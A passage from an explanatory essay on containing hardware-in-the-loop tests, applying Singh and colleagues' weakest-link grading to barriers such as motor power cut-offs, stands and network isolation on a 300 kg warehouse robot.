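Most engineers would write down the first five entries anyway. The last is probably the most useful, because in it they have to state what the boundary does not stop. If the corvette's crew had filled in this table accurately, B would have read "simulators at positions 1 and 2" and R "live missiles connected at positions 3 and 4".

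R also covers the risk that a result won't hold outside the sandbox, for example because a friction value was wrong, so the framework puts containment and transfer in the same list.

### When failures reach the physical world

Singh and colleagues divide testing into six stages: fixed benchmarks, pure simulation, software in the loop, hardware in the loop, supervised field trials, and monitoring after release. They call hardware in the loop the first stage where failures reach the physical world. They want network isolation and access control from the software-in-the-loop stage onwards, and also physical protection from the hardware-in-the-loop stage onwards. This protection includes emergency stops and *interlocks*, which prevent a machine from operating until a safety condition is met, such as a gate being closed.

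This is a sensible rule for deciding when to put up a fence, although a power rig needs much more protection than a bench with dummy loads.

The NORAD alert shows that earlier stages can also have physical effects, because a test can reach the physical world through anyone or anything that acts on its data. Nobody had connected the simulated attack to an aircraft or a missile, but the warning computers passed it to people, who launched aircraft. The framework partly allows for this, because it lists unsafe network connections among the risks of software-in-the-loop testing.

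Passing one stage of testing also doesn't remove the need for another. A team that has tested a real controller on a bench may still need pure simulation to cover thousands of situations.

### A claim is no stronger than its weakest support

The framework grades the evidence from a sandbox on fifteen points, including containment, timing, actuator realism and transfer to real operation. The possible grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong. If there is too little information, the grade is Unclear, which counts the same as Absent.

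For a claim D, let Rel(D) be the points that are necessary for it, meaning that a failure on any one of them would invalidate the claim. If e(d) is the grade on point d, the support for the claim is

E(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D).

Singh and colleagues apply this to a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers, sensors and pumps. Suppose someone claims that a program would protect a real plant because it detects most of the attacks researchers stage on the testbed. The evidence is Strong on six points, including containment and the use of real hardware, but Weak on whether the results carry over to a different plant. The testbed also covers only a fixed set of attacks. The claim is therefore only Weak, and more realistic pumps wouldn't raise that rating. The narrower claim that the program detects these attacks on this testbed has much better support.

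The result depends heavily on which of the fifteen points someone counts as necessary. The paper proposes taking them from the safety standard that covers the claim, but standards rarely match the points one to one, so the choice still has to be justified. The grades are also the authors' own judgements, not an independent panel's.

The minimum also discards information, because a rig with one weak point gets the same overall grade as a rig with ten. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers on the credibility of simulations considered combining scores this way and decided to keep them separate. They prefer the minimum because people tend to read too much into good test results. That is a good reason to use it as a limit on what to claim, but engineers who want to improve a rig need the separate grades.

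### Combining barriers

Applying the minimum directly to safety barriers would give the wrong answer, because adding a weak software flag to a strong power cut-off doesn't make the rig less safe. Suppose the robot's motors can move only if the flag fails and someone has also left the motor power connected. If each barrier fails in one session in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in one session in 10,000.

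Independence is a strong assumption, because a technician in a hurry may skip both checks, much as the crew in Kaohsiung broke four rules in one morning. It is more cautious to grade each route by its best barrier alone.

Barriers on different routes can't compensate for each other at all. The most secure power cut-off does nothing to stop a false message from reaching another robot. So the rig as a whole is only as well contained as its worst route:

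containment = the lowest grade among the routes, where each route has the grade of its best barrier.

This is consistent with the framework's rule, since each route is necessary for the claim that the test can't hurt anyone.

### Four barriers on the warehouse robot

Suppose the engineers test the controller inside a complete robot. The robot stands in a test bay with its fork raised, and the warehouse network connects it to the other robots.

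A *software flag* makes the program discard its motor commands, as PX4's `lockdown` flag does. It costs nothing and leaves the rest of the robot working. But it is part of the software under test, so a bug or a wrong start-up option can disable it while the motors still have power.

*Removing motor power* means opening a switch or unplugging the supply to the drive and lift motors. A wrong command then can't drive the motors, whatever the software does. Someone could close the switch again, so engineers commonly padlock it open and keep the key. The controller may detect that the motors are missing and enter its fallback mode, in which case the rig has to simulate them. The fork will also come down unless something else holds it up.

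A *mechanical restraint* holds the robot in place while its motors run. Engineers can put the robot on stands with its wheels off the floor and push a steel pin through the lift. People still have to keep fingers and sleeves away from the wheels.

A strap is a poorer restraint than it looks. To accelerate a 300 kg robot at 2 m/s², the wheels have to push with 300 × 2 = 600 N, so a strap rated at 3,000 N seems to have plenty to spare. If the strap is slack, though, the robot may reach 2 m/s before it pulls tight. The strap then has to absorb 600 J. If it stretches by 2 cm, the average force is

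600 J / 0.02 m = 30,000 N,

ten times its rating. The strap would have to be tight from the start, or far stronger.

*Network isolation* puts the rig on its own network with no connection to the rest of the warehouse. This keeps simulated scans and positions from reaching other robots, and keeps those robots' messages from disturbing the test. Both are a concern with ROS 2, where programs on the same network find each other automatically unless someone has given them different domain numbers. A separate cable and switch keep the rig isolated even if somebody forgets to set the domain number. Isolation also cuts the robot off from the computer that assigns its jobs, so the rig has to simulate that computer. It does not stop the robot's own wheels or fork from moving.

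The table gives a rough grade to each barrier on each route, assuming that the engineers have tested it.

| Barrier | Simulated data reaches other robots | Wrong command moves this robot | Stored energy escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flag | Absent | Weak | Absent |
| Motor power removed | Absent | Strong | Weak, because the fork may fall |
| Wheels on stands, fork pinned | Absent | Moderate, because the wheels still turn | Moderate, because the battery stays charged |
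| Separate network | Strong | Absent | Absent |

The overall containment grade depends on the worst-protected route. With only the software flag, two routes have no protection, so containment is Absent. Removing the motor power makes the second column Strong, but containment remains Absent because false data can still reach the other robots. Adding a separate network raises containment to Weak, and the fork is then the worst remaining problem. Pinning the fork or lowering it to the floor raises containment to Moderate.

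### What the barriers do to the test

The same barriers also limit what the test can show. A claim that the robot will stop in time on the warehouse floor needs evidence about its motors, its brakes and the floor. Removing motor power takes the motors out of the test, which raises the grade for containment but lowers the one for realistic actuators.

Stands keep the real motors and their electronics in the test, but the wheels turn in the air. The wheels speed up faster than on the floor and the motors draw less current, so testers might never notice an overheating problem. Rollers with an adjustable load would correct some of this, but they cost more and add moving parts that need guards.

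A software flag disturbs the test least, and relying on it alone may be reasonable on a small robot that can't hurt anyone. On a 300 kg machine, engineers could start with the motor power off, fix the bugs they find, and then restore power with the wheels on stands.

### Testing the barriers first

In the framework, containment is Strong only if the engineers have documented and tested the barriers. Singh and colleagues ask for evidence such as a network diagram, firewall rules and records of interlock tests. A label on the switch or a message on the screen is not enough. The PX4 user, for example, saw a message that the actuators were live, but the servos did not move.

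The safest way to test one barrier is to keep another in place. With the wheels on stands and people clear of the robot, an engineer can set the software flag, command 0.1 m/s and watch whether the wheels turn. To check the power cut-off, the engineer waits for the capacitors to discharge, then measures the voltage at the motor terminals. To check the network barrier, the engineer can send a harmless message with a unique number from the rig while a second computer looks for it on the warehouse side.

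Each result is valid only until someone changes the setup. In Kaohsiung, the four connectors came off and went back on within one morning. An officer who inspected the launchers while the connectors were in the radar room would have found both live missiles safely disconnected.
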